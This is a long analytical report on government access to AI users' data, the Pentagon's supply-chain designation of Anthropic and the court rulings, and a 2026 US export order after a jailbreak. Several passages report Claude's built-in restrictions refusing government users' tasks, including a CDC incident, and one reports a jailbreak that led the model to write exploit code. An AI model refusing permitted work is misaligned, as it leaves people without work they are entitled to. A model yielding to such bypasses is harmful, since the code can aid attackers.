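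Under OpenAI's policy, an American agency that wants a European user's chats should also go through Ireland. A US court might still use the CLOUD Act to order the American parent company to hand them over.

OpenAI promises to notify users before it discloses their data, unless the law forbids it, there is an emergency, or someone has hijacked the account. If a gag order prevents notice, OpenAI tells the user once the order expires. Anthropic makes a similar promise in its report, with an exception for emergencies, but does not commit to giving notice before disclosure. In its commercial contract, it also agrees to cooperate with a customer's efforts to block or narrow a demand. Notice matters because the user often has the strongest reason to challenge a demand in court. American judges can forbid companies from giving notice, and often do so in criminal investigations.

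### What the figures leave out

Companies may report national security demands only in ranges. OpenAI reported 0 to 249 demands for the second half of 2025, affecting 0 to 249 accounts. Anthropic reported 0 to 99 for 2024, using a narrower range that the law allows only after a year's delay. Both companies may have received none, and OpenAI's upper limit implies that the US government was not using these orders to collect chats from millions of its accounts. These figures exclude interception abroad and orders to a cloud company that stores a customer's copies of the chats. Some foreign orders, such as the British notice to Apple, are also secret.

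Companies also send data to the authorities without being asked. In the first half of 2026 OpenAI made 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearinghouse for suspected child abuse material, and received 794 government requests of all kinds. US law requires companies to report such material when they find it, and the centre passes reports to police in many countries. Most users whose material reaches the police were therefore probably first flagged by the company's own scanning.

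### The order to keep deleted chats

In 2025 a private lawsuit affected far more users than any of these requests. The New York Times and other publishers were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and argued that people who used ChatGPT to get around paywalls might delete the evidence. On 13 May Ona Wang, a federal magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve all model output it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI normally erased chats within 30 days of users deleting them.

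The order covered people using the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, and most API customers. It did not cover the Enterprise and Edu versions, or API customers whose contracts required OpenAI to store nothing. A company with such a contract was better protected than a private user in any country. OpenAI kept the chats in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could open. One user tried to intervene, calling the order mass surveillance, but Wang denied the request. In June, district judge Sidney Stein rejected OpenAI's objection to the order.

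For European users, the order conflicted with EU data protection law, which lets people have their data erased and forbids companies to keep it longer than necessary. A company may refuse to erase data if EU or member state law requires it to keep the data, but an American order does not qualify. OpenAI could have used another exception, for data needed for legal claims, to keep chats relevant to the lawsuit, but hardly to keep every deleted chat in Europe. It obeyed the order while objecting to it, and told users that the demand did not match its privacy standards. No European regulator is known to have fined it for this.

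OpenAI and the publishers later agreed to end the order, and Wang approved the agreement on 9 October 2025. OpenAI could resume deleting chats as usual from 26 September, except for certain accounts that the publishers had flagged. It had to keep what it had already saved, reportedly except for chats from the EEA, Switzerland and Britain. European law seems to have eventually helped users there, but OpenAI had already followed the American order for months.

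The publishers also asked to read 120 million chats. OpenAI offered a sample of 20 million, then tried to hand over only the relevant ones. Wang ordered it to hand over the whole sample with identifying details removed, and Stein upheld the order in January 2026. The sample came from consumer chats between December 2022 and November 2024, before the preservation order. Removing names and addresses doesn't fully protect users, because people often describe their jobs, families and illnesses in their chats.

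## Pentagon contracts whose surveillance limits protect only Americans

Governments ask AI companies for users' chats, and they also buy the companies' models. In early 2026 the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, broke with Anthropic because the company would not drop two limits on how the military could use Claude. One of them banned mass surveillance, but only of Americans. On the day of the break, OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon whose surveillance limits also protect only Americans.

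### Claude's military work before the dispute

US intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024, according to the undisputed facts in Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI deals worth up to $200 million each, according to Salem's *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reports that for a long time only Anthropic's system could run in the Pentagon's classified cloud.

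Anthropic gave the military looser terms than it gave ordinary customers. By January 2026 these terms allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. They still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either ban. It could not see the military's prompts or the risk score that Claude Gov recorded for each one.

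The military also used Claude in operations abroad. On 3 January 2026, American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes media reports in the court record that said Anthropic had raised concerns with the software company Palantir about its technology's role in the operation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reported that the Pentagon's chief digital officer said in March that the military was using Anthropic's products in its operations in Iran and would need more than a month to begin replacing them.

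### The demand for all lawful uses

In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began negotiating over putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop every restriction and let the military and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

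Amodei gave practical reasons for both. He did not think Claude was reliable enough to run a weapon without supervision. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes things possible that existing law "was not written to address". For example, the law may let an agency buy records about millions of people. In the past, the agency would not have had enough analysts to read them all, but a model can. Anthropic therefore objected to some surveillance that was probably legal, so a promise to obey the law did not satisfy it.

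On 9 January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" term into all its AI contracts. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reports that the Pentagon was pressing four leading laboratories to accept such terms even for intelligence collection and weapons development. In Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026), a senior official said the Pentagon would make Anthropic "pay a price" for forcing it to find another supplier.

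Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence requires. The threats were hard to reconcile, because together they treated Claude as both dangerous and indispensable.

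Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. As worded, the ban applied to the cloud companies Anthropic depends on.

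Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, had also written the memo declaring it a threat. On the morning of 4 March he e-mailed Amodei about a new draft contract and said they were "very close", but they did not reach a deal.

### Two statutes and two rulings

Hegseth had relied on two statutes. Challenges under them go to different courts, so Anthropic sued in both on 9 March. The statutes define a supply-chain risk in similar but not identical words. The older one, section 3252, covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers "any person" who may do such things or "otherwise manipulate" a product to deny or disrupt its use.

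Lin, a judge in San Francisco, heard the case about section 3252. She temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on almost all its claims on 27 August. She held that the statute is aimed at covert sabotage and does not apply to a supplier that openly insists on contract terms. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and that it had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to bar military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.

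The case under the 2018 Act went to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. On 8 April the court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage the military's AI supply during a war, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the court ruled two to one for the government.

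The majority read the 2018 Act much more broadly than Lin had read section 3252. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, explains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow it. On this reading, a supplier can be a risk without a bad motive. The majority wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The verbs around "manipulate" include "sabotage", and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued in dissent that Congress meant deceptive and subversive acts, not "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

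The judges reached different conclusions about sabotage, but they were interpreting different statutes, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of hers. Their findings on free speech do conflict. Lin found that Anthropic was punished for its public statements, while the D.C. Circuit majority found that it was punished for refusing a contract term. The majority's explanation is plausible for the exclusion from Pentagon systems, because a military that wants unrestricted software has a reason to stop buying restricted software regardless of what its maker says publicly. But it does not explain why Trump also cut Anthropic off from agencies with no military role, or why Hegseth tried to stop Pentagon contractors from dealing with Anthropic in their unrelated business.

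Anthropic can therefore still sell to civilian agencies and do ordinary business with military contractors, but neither the Pentagon nor its contractors may build Claude into Pentagon information systems. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Frazier criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat (*Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, 2026). By 20 November the court had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse thinks it probably will, because it has reversed decisions favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case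 Next?*, 2026).

### A supplier that can change its own model

Michael's four-page memo contained the government's whole case for the designation. In it, he warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. The government later abandoned this claim. Anthropic delivers Claude Gov as a finished model, and once the military has installed it, the company cannot change it or shut it down. In this respect, Claude Gov is more like a model with published weights than the hosted Claude that the public uses.

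The Pentagon could keep using the version of Claude it had already tested, but the appeals court's majority said that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". It would therefore need newer versions, and Anthropic trains each new model to follow principles that the company has written. The majority noted that Anthropic "encodes restrictions into Claude". At the hearing in May, two of the judges had worried about the technology itself. Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

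Lin had considered the same risk and judged it to be small. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test every new version before installing it, and the Pentagon decides when to install it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. Testing is good at catching open refusals, which show up when a tester enters realistic prompts, but it is less reliable at catching deliberately hidden behaviour, because a tester may never enter the prompt that triggers it. Any AI supplier could hide something in a model, though, and the government had no evidence that Anthropic had done so or planned to.

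The majority had some evidence of refusals. It said that Claude's restrictions had stopped the model from doing tasks for government users more than once. The incident that the government cited repeatedly in Lin's court involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Anthropic worked with the agency and its partners to fix the problem. The incident shows that a model's built-in limits can interfere with a government's work, but it hardly shows that Claude Gov would fail in battle.

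The government could have made a security argument about Anthropic's foreign employees, but Lin's account of its case does not include one. The passages she quotes from Michael's memo are about the company's terms, its statements to the press and its control over the model.

The ruling could also apply to Anthropic's competitors. OpenAI says it runs its own safety filters on the Pentagon's system and can update them, so it has more day-to-day influence over what the military can do with its model than Anthropic had. On the majority's reading, that influence is also a supply-chain risk if the defense secretary says it is. Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

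### OpenAI's contract, clause by clause

OpenAI published parts of its contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) on 28 February and added two clauses on 2 March. The first published clause lets the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes", the phrase Anthropic had refused to accept without exceptions. The clauses after it set limits, mostly by referring to existing law.

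The weapons clause bars the system from directing autonomous weapons on its own, but only where the law or the Pentagon's own policy "requires human control", so it prohibits nothing where no rule demands that control. Anthropic's ban had no such condition. OpenAI relies more on how it delivers the model, which runs only in the cloud and not on the weapons themselves.

The contract requires any handling of private information for intelligence to comply with the Fourth Amendment, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, Executive Order 12333 and other rules. These are real constraints on surveillance of Americans. But the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches, does not generally protect foreigners outside the United States, as the Supreme Court held in 1990. Both the executive order and Section 702 of the surveillance act authorise the collection of foreigners' communications, so an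 agency can collect a German's messages under Section 702 and still comply with the contract. The relevant Pentagon directives do require "a defined foreign intelligence purpose", which rules out idle curiosity but is easy to meet.

The next sentence prohibits "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons’ private information". It protects no one else, and it seems to allow constrained monitoring of Americans. Another clause bars using the system for domestic law enforcement, except where the law lets the military take part.

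The first addition of 2 March partly closed the gap for Americans by forbidding the military to use the system intentionally for domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals". Under the second, the ban covers "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including with personal data that the government has bought, which addresses the bulk purchases of records that Amodei's argument suggests. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" still leave room for information about Americans that the military picks up while watching foreigners.

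OpenAI also said the Pentagon had "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the service without a new agreement. This exclusion matters more to foreigners than anything in the quoted clauses, because the NSA does much of America's electronic spying abroad. But the exclusion does not appear in the published clauses, and the Pentagon and OpenAI can end it by signing another contract. It also does not cover the CIA, which is outside the Pentagon and would need its own contract.

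OpenAI says that later changes in law cannot weaken these protections because the contract refers to the laws "as they exist today". The published text only partly supports this. It gives the date of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, but it cites the surveillance laws by name and original year, which lawyers normally read as including later amendments. An unpublished clause may settle the question.

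OpenAI says that its filters and security-cleared staff can verify that the military does not cross its red lines. This is an advantage over Anthropic's arrangement, in which Anthropic saw nothing of how the military used its models. But OpenAI's red line on surveillance covers only "mass domestic surveillance", so if a filter detected mass surveillance of Kenyans, nothing in the published terms would require OpenAI to stop it.

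### A user in Nairobi and a user in Berlin

The contract governs what the military may do with the model. The military can feed the model data from any source, so its use can affect foreigners who have never used ChatGPT. The contract does not give the Pentagon access to anyone's ChatGPT conversations. American agencies that wanted a foreign user's chats would send OpenAI a directive under Section 702, with or without a Pentagon contract.

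Suppose an analyst at US Africa Command, which runs American military operations on most of the continent, buys location records for two million phones in Kenya. The analyst asks the model to list every phone that has been near certain mosques in Nairobi, guess who owns each one and work out whom the owners meet. The March clauses would forbid this if the phones belonged to Americans, but they do not forbid it for Kenyans. The exclusion of intelligence agencies might not prevent it either, since Africa Command is a military command. In 2020 another military command, US Special Operations Command, confirmed to the news site Motherboard that it had bought access to phone location data for missions overseas, and said that it followed procedures to protect Americans' privacy.

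The contract protects a user in Berlin no better than one in Kenya, but other law gives the Berlin user slightly more protection. President Biden's 2022 order limiting American electronic spying covers targets of any nationality, but only people from countries approved by the US attorney general can take complaints to the Data Protection Review Court. The approved countries include Germany, as part of the EU, but not Kenya. Even so, the Berlin user would have to suspect she was being watched before she could complain, and the court would not tell her whether she was right.

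The contract protects a German with permanent residence in Texas because permanent residents count as US persons. It does not protect a German student in Boston who lacks that status, although the Fourth Amendment gives her some protection while she is in the country.

### Google, xAI and the NSA's use of Mythos

Unlike OpenAI, Google and xAI do not appear to have published their contract clauses. Both faced the same demand for "all lawful purposes", according to Capital Brief's summary of Axios's reporting, and Hegseth's January memo requires that term in every Pentagon AI contract. At the February meeting, Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised Anthropic's concerns. He was bargaining at the time, so this is weak evidence of what Google and xAI had told the Pentagon. Their contracts still probably protect foreigners no better than OpenAI's, because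 neither company would have had an obvious way to get more from the Pentagon.

Anthropic's own terms were in one respect worse for foreigners than OpenAI's. They allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, and no known term excluded the NSA. On 7 April 2026, a month after the designation, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it offered to selected organisations for finding and fixing security flaws. Lin's order cites news reports that the NSA began deploying Mythos around that time. She counted the government's interest in Mythos as evidence against its claim in her court that it could not trust Anthropic.

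The order does not say what the NSA used Mythos for. The agency both protects American government networks and breaks into foreign ones, and a model that finds flaws is useful for both. If the reports are right and the usual national security terms applied, Anthropic's contract would have allowed the NSA to use the model against a foreign network. If the NSA did so, Anthropic would have been helping it spy on foreigners just after losing its Pentagon business over the surveillance of Americans, and would not have broken any promise it had made.

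### Whether the limits should cover foreigners

The law scholar Kristina Irion made the main objection within two weeks of the break, observing that neither company had expressed qualms about mass surveillance itself and that limits confined to Americans leave the rest of the world "a legitimate target". She treats privacy as a human right regardless of nationality, citing the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. The United States ratified the treaty in 1992 but has long maintained that it does not apply to people outside American territory. A user in Nairobi has no court in which to challenge that view, so Irion's argument is much stronger as a criticism of the companies than as a basis for a lawsuit.

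Some critics object that AI companies treat their foreign customers as expendable. This is fair to the extent that the companies claim to serve all of humanity. But the contracts protect an American who has never used ChatGPT and not a German who pays for it every month, so being a customer makes no difference.

Amodei's January essay, which called for a hard line against "AI abuses within democracies" and warned of totalitarianism, suggests a reason to put Americans first. A government that watches its own people can arrest its opponents and hold on to power, whereas it has less control over people who live elsewhere. This is a good reason to ban domestic surveillance first but a poor reason to protect only Americans, because the US government can also bomb people abroad, and it can refuse them visas or blacklist them, as it did to judges of the International Criminal Court.

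Defenders of the contracts reply that spying on other countries is legitimate for a state. Nearly all states do it, and few people would want the United States to know nothing of Iran's nuclear programme. That justifies targeted espionage, but Anthropic's exception for Americans banned only mass surveillance, and the same ban for foreigners would have left most ordinary spying untouched. In May 2020 Germany's Constitutional Court held that the constitution's protection of private communications also covers foreigners abroad, and it required stricter limits and independent oversight for the foreign intelligence service. Parliament rewrote the law, and the service still intercepts foreign communications in bulk. A state can evidently give foreigners some legal protection without ending its foreign intelligence work, though the German service has far less to do than the NSA.

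Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the appeals court, makes a related reply about who should decide. He says that a supplier should not hold "a private veto over lawful operations". According to AFPI, he would leave the terms of war to those "most accountable to the American people". This is a serious argument when the people under surveillance are American voters, who can replace a government that abuses its powers. But such accountability does very little for Kenyans, who cannot vote in American elections.

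Another defence is that a company can bargain only where its home law supports its demands. American law protects Americans from their own government, so a supplier that asks for limits on domestic surveillance can say it is asking for something close to what the constitution already requires. This defence has some merit, since OpenAI said that the Pentagon already considered mass domestic surveillance illegal, which presumably made it easier to put the ban in writing. But Anthropic was asking for more than the law required even for Americans, and its weapons exception would mainly have protected foreigners, since American weapons are most likely to hit them. Microsoft enforced its own ban on mass surveillance against Unit 8200 for the benefit of Palestinians, whom American law did not protect. A supplier can therefore ask for a term that covers foreigners, although the Pentagon, having refused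 Anthropic's exception for Americans, would almost certainly have refused one for everybody.

The last defence is that allies benefit from American intelligence. American intercepts reportedly helped German police find the Sauerland group, which was planning bomb attacks in 2007. But the benefits go mainly to governments, while ordinary people lose privacy. Being an ally also did not protect Germany from surveillance. In 2013, leaked documents indicated that the NSA had monitored Chancellor Angela Merkel's mobile phone. A shared interest in stopping bombers is a reason to share intelligence about them, but it does not require collecting everyone else's data.

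The critics are right that the companies could have asked for more, but the companies probably would not have got it, as their defenders say. Irion expects little from contracts. She thinks that only restrictions built into a model would reliably prevent its use for mass surveillance, and that states should agree on binding rules. The September ruling makes built-in restrictions harder to adopt, because the majority treated those in Claude as a lawful reason to exclude it. An American company that trained its models to refuse the mass surveillance of foreigners would risk the same exclusion.

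### What employees and customers did

More than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, Fortune (2026) reported. Lin counted 38 signatories from the AI field in the order. They warned that the blacklisting would damage the American AI industry and discourage experts from discussing the technology's dangers. Signing a public brief against the government took some courage, especially when the signatories' own employers were selling to the Pentagon. But the two companies employ thousands of people, the signatories were self-selected, and they were defending an American company's right to disagree with its government. The brief is therefore weak evidence of how many AI researchers object to the surveillance of foreigners.

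Anthropic told the court that more than 100 business customers had contacted it about the government's measures, expressing "deep fear, confusion, and doubt". A partner with a contract worth several million dollars a year switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full measures would cut its revenue from military contractors and related clients by 50 to 100 percent, and its total 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. The company was trying to prove harm, so it had a strong reason to collect such examples. It had said the previous September that it had more than 300,000 business customers, so well under one in a thousand had contacted it. Those customers were worried about being associated with a blacklisted supplier. Their reaction shows that a home government can frighten a company's customers, but it isn't evidence that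 they cared about the company's surveillance policy.

The government replied that Anthropic's revenue had kept growing in the spring. Lin gave this little weight because she had blocked the measures by then. The growth therefore can't show what the full ban would have cost. It also doesn't show that customers rewarded Anthropic for its stand, since demand for AI was rising quickly anyway.

OpenAI's revision of 2 March may be better evidence that public reaction matters. Within three days of reaching the agreement, amid public criticism, the company had obtained clearer wording from the Pentagon. The timing suggests that the criticism helped, though OpenAI said only that it wanted to make its principles "as clear as possible". Both new clauses were about Americans. The only change that clearly helped anyone else was the exclusion of the NSA, which OpenAI announced in the same update.

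## The June 2026 US order barring foreigners from two Anthropic models

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred foreigners from accessing Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk three months earlier. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. The government withdrew the order 18 days later, before any court had ruled on it.

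### From launch to shutdown

On 2 June President Trump issued Executive Order 14409, which created a voluntary arrangement for AI developers to show the government their most capable models before release. Officials could examine a model for up to 30 days, mainly to assess how useful it would be in cyberattacks, and help the developer choose "trusted partners" to receive it first. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) notes that the executive order expressly does not create a mandatory licence. Agencies had until August to write the procedures.

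Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week later, on 9 June. They are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for finding and fixing security flaws. Fable 5 was for the public. Smaller AI systems called classifiers checked users' requests to Fable 5 and passed those about subjects such as hacking to an older model, Opus 4.8. The US government and Britain's AI Security Institute helped test these safeguards before the launch. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the US government had also approved the release (Freifeld, 2026).

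The order came by letter on Friday 12 June at 5:21 p.m. Washington time. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence before exporting either model to any country or releasing it to a foreign national inside the United States. He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times (2026), which reprinted Bloomberg's report on the letter. HSF Kramer says Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic announced the same day that it was shutting down both models, while its other models kept working. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected to the recall of a product deployed to "hundreds of millions of people".

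Lutnick had used an is-informed letter, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses to tell an individual company that it needs a licence for a named item. The requirement applies at once, without public notice or comment. The department had sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). Lutnick's letter covered every foreign national. In July, the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that the letter had not needed approval from the State, Defense or Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications, S&P Global reported.

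### Why Americans lost access too

To block only the people the order covered, Anthropic would have had to distinguish foreigners from US citizens and permanent residents. It had no reliable way to do this in real time, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). An internet address or a payment card shows roughly where a user is, but not the user's citizenship. Blocking all traffic from abroad would have cut off an American in Berlin while leaving access open to a German student in Boston, whom the letter prohibited Anthropic from serving. Business accounts were harder still, because an American bank may have staff in several countries using the same account.

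The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Rozenshtein (2026) pointed out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that this could keep some of the researchers needed to fix the problem away from the model. In his account of surveillance intermediaries, Rozenshtein, a law professor, predicts that companies will delay and litigate. Anthropic did neither, because each further hour of service to foreigners could have been a violation.

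Anthropic's shutdown went further than the order required, but the company had a better excuse than Microsoft did when it cut off Nayara Energy, because Anthropic had received a signed order addressed to it.

According to Anthropic, nobody outside the company regained access to either model before 26 June, and Fable 5 remained unavailable until 1 July. Some news reports in June wrongly claimed that Anthropic had already restored the models with nationality checks.

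The government began to relax the order by approving institutions, which avoided the problem of checking individuals. On 26 June Lutnick let more than 100 American institutions use Mythos 5 and exempted their foreign employees, as well as Anthropic's. Access therefore depended on a person's employer, and even Americans could not use the model if their company was not listed.

Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to say it may collect data on citizenship and nationality. HSF Kramer presumes it did so to comply with the order. Other companies may follow, because the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need to check users' nationality (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

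Such checks would help Americans more than foreigners. The government's June order also took the model away from American companies, which gave the government a reason to settle quickly. If Anthropic could reliably identify foreigners, a future order could cut off only them, and the government would face less pressure at home to lift it.

### How serious the bypass was

The government acted after researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and rents it computing power, found a jailbreak, or a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers got the model to identify a number of software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Lutnick warned in his letter of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models.

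David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable. According to Rozenshtein's summary, Sacks said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused because it "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety". Administration officials also accused Anthropic of not responding seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

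Anthropic replied that other models could do what Fable 5 had done. It gave them the same tasks and found that several less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, identified the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much weaker model, and Kimi K2.7, made by the Chinese company Moonshot. If these results are right, barring foreigners from Fable 5 could not have kept this particular ability from Chinese intelligence. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter on 14 June asking the government to lift the restrictions.

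Anthropic had an obvious interest in these results, but it named the models, so anyone with the Amazon report could repeat the tests. The government has published no tests of its own. But the government's worry may have been broader, because a bypass that produces something harmless may be a first step towards one that unlocks everything the model can do. Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find such a "universal" jailbreak, though nobody had found one for Fable 5 by 30 June.

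Kessler told the House committee that the order rested on an evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". He declined to confirm a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised the matter with the White House. Asked who had done the evaluation, he pointed to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. That assessment is hard to reconcile with a worldwide ban, unless CAISI's researchers later revised it or the government relied on something it has not disclosed.

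The charge of recklessness depends less on what the model could do than on how long Anthropic had to respond. It would be reckless to refuse for a week to withdraw a dangerous product, but not to ask for written evidence on a Friday afternoon. In its 12 June statement, Anthropic said that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick when his department had first raised its concerns and whether it had given Anthropic a chance to fix them.

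During the shutdown, Anthropic trained a new classifier for Fable 5 that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also interrupts harmless coding work more often. The order may have sped this up. Anthropic could presumably have done the same work with the model online, as companies normally do when they patch software, but people could have used the technique in the meantime.

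The administration was probably worried about hacking by advanced models in general, and treated Anthropic more harshly than it would have treated a company it trusted. Two weeks after the order, it also limited the release of a model by OpenAI, which had a Pentagon contract and no similar quarrel with the government. Still, the government's hostility to Anthropic makes its motives suspect. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order and said it vindicated his own break with the company, and the government reportedly planned no similar controls on comparable models.

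### Whether using a model counts as an export

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal provisions Lutnick cited. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department impose interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence for an item if there is an unacceptable risk that the item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries.

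Suppose a designer in Nairobi uses Fable 5 to write an invoice. The order lawfully applies to her only if export law controls the model, her use of it counts as an export to Kenya, and her access creates a risk that a military intelligence service in China, Russia or another listed country will get the model. When the German student in Boston uses Fable 5, nothing leaves the United States, so the department needs the rule on deemed exports. That rule treats the release of technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's latest country of citizenship or permanent residence. For her, that would be Germany, an American ally.

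Rozenshtein distinguished three things the government might be trying to control. The table shows whom each control would affect and what difficulties it would face.

| What the government controls | Who would need a licence | Main legal difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Foreign staff who handle them, and foreigners who receive a copy | Does not reach ordinary users, who never receive the weights |
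| Particular outputs, such as attack code | Foreigners who obtain those outputs | The letter names the models and no outputs |
| Any use of the model | Every foreign user | BIS has long held that remote use of software is not an export |

A control on technology best fits the models' weights, since they are the technology itself. Applying it to outputs requires a more inventive reading. The regulations define technology to include information necessary for developing or using other controlled items, so a model's instructions for a controlled hacking tool might qualify, but an invoice it drafted would not. Mayer Brown notes that the letter identifies no controlled items for which the models are necessary.

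The government therefore had to treat use as an export, contrary to what its own agency had told companies for years. In advisory opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS concluded that giving foreigners remote access to software or computing power is not an export, provided they cannot download the software or obtain controlled technology. All three opinions were still on its website in June. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein take the bill as a sign that BIS did not already have this power. The bill is decent but not conclusive evidence of that, because legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubts about a power that an agency already claims.

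*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, examines the word "release". BIS explained in 2016 that technology is released only when someone actually learns something about it, and that potential access is not enough. A person who uses Fable 5 sees its answers but never its weights, architecture or source code. The essay anticipates that the government will reply that users can copy a model by distillation, which means asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this.

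The essay answers that engineers can sometimes work backwards from an ordinary finished program to its source code, yet the deemed export rule still excludes finished programs. This is a good argument for the student in Boston but less useful to the designer in Nairobi, because sending a finished program abroad is an export. Her better argument is that Anthropic sends her only text, not a program.

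The essay also suggests that Anthropic might have relied on an exception for software that is already widely available. That argument seems weaker, because Anthropic had made answers from Fable 5 widely available but kept the model itself on its own servers or those of its cloud partners.

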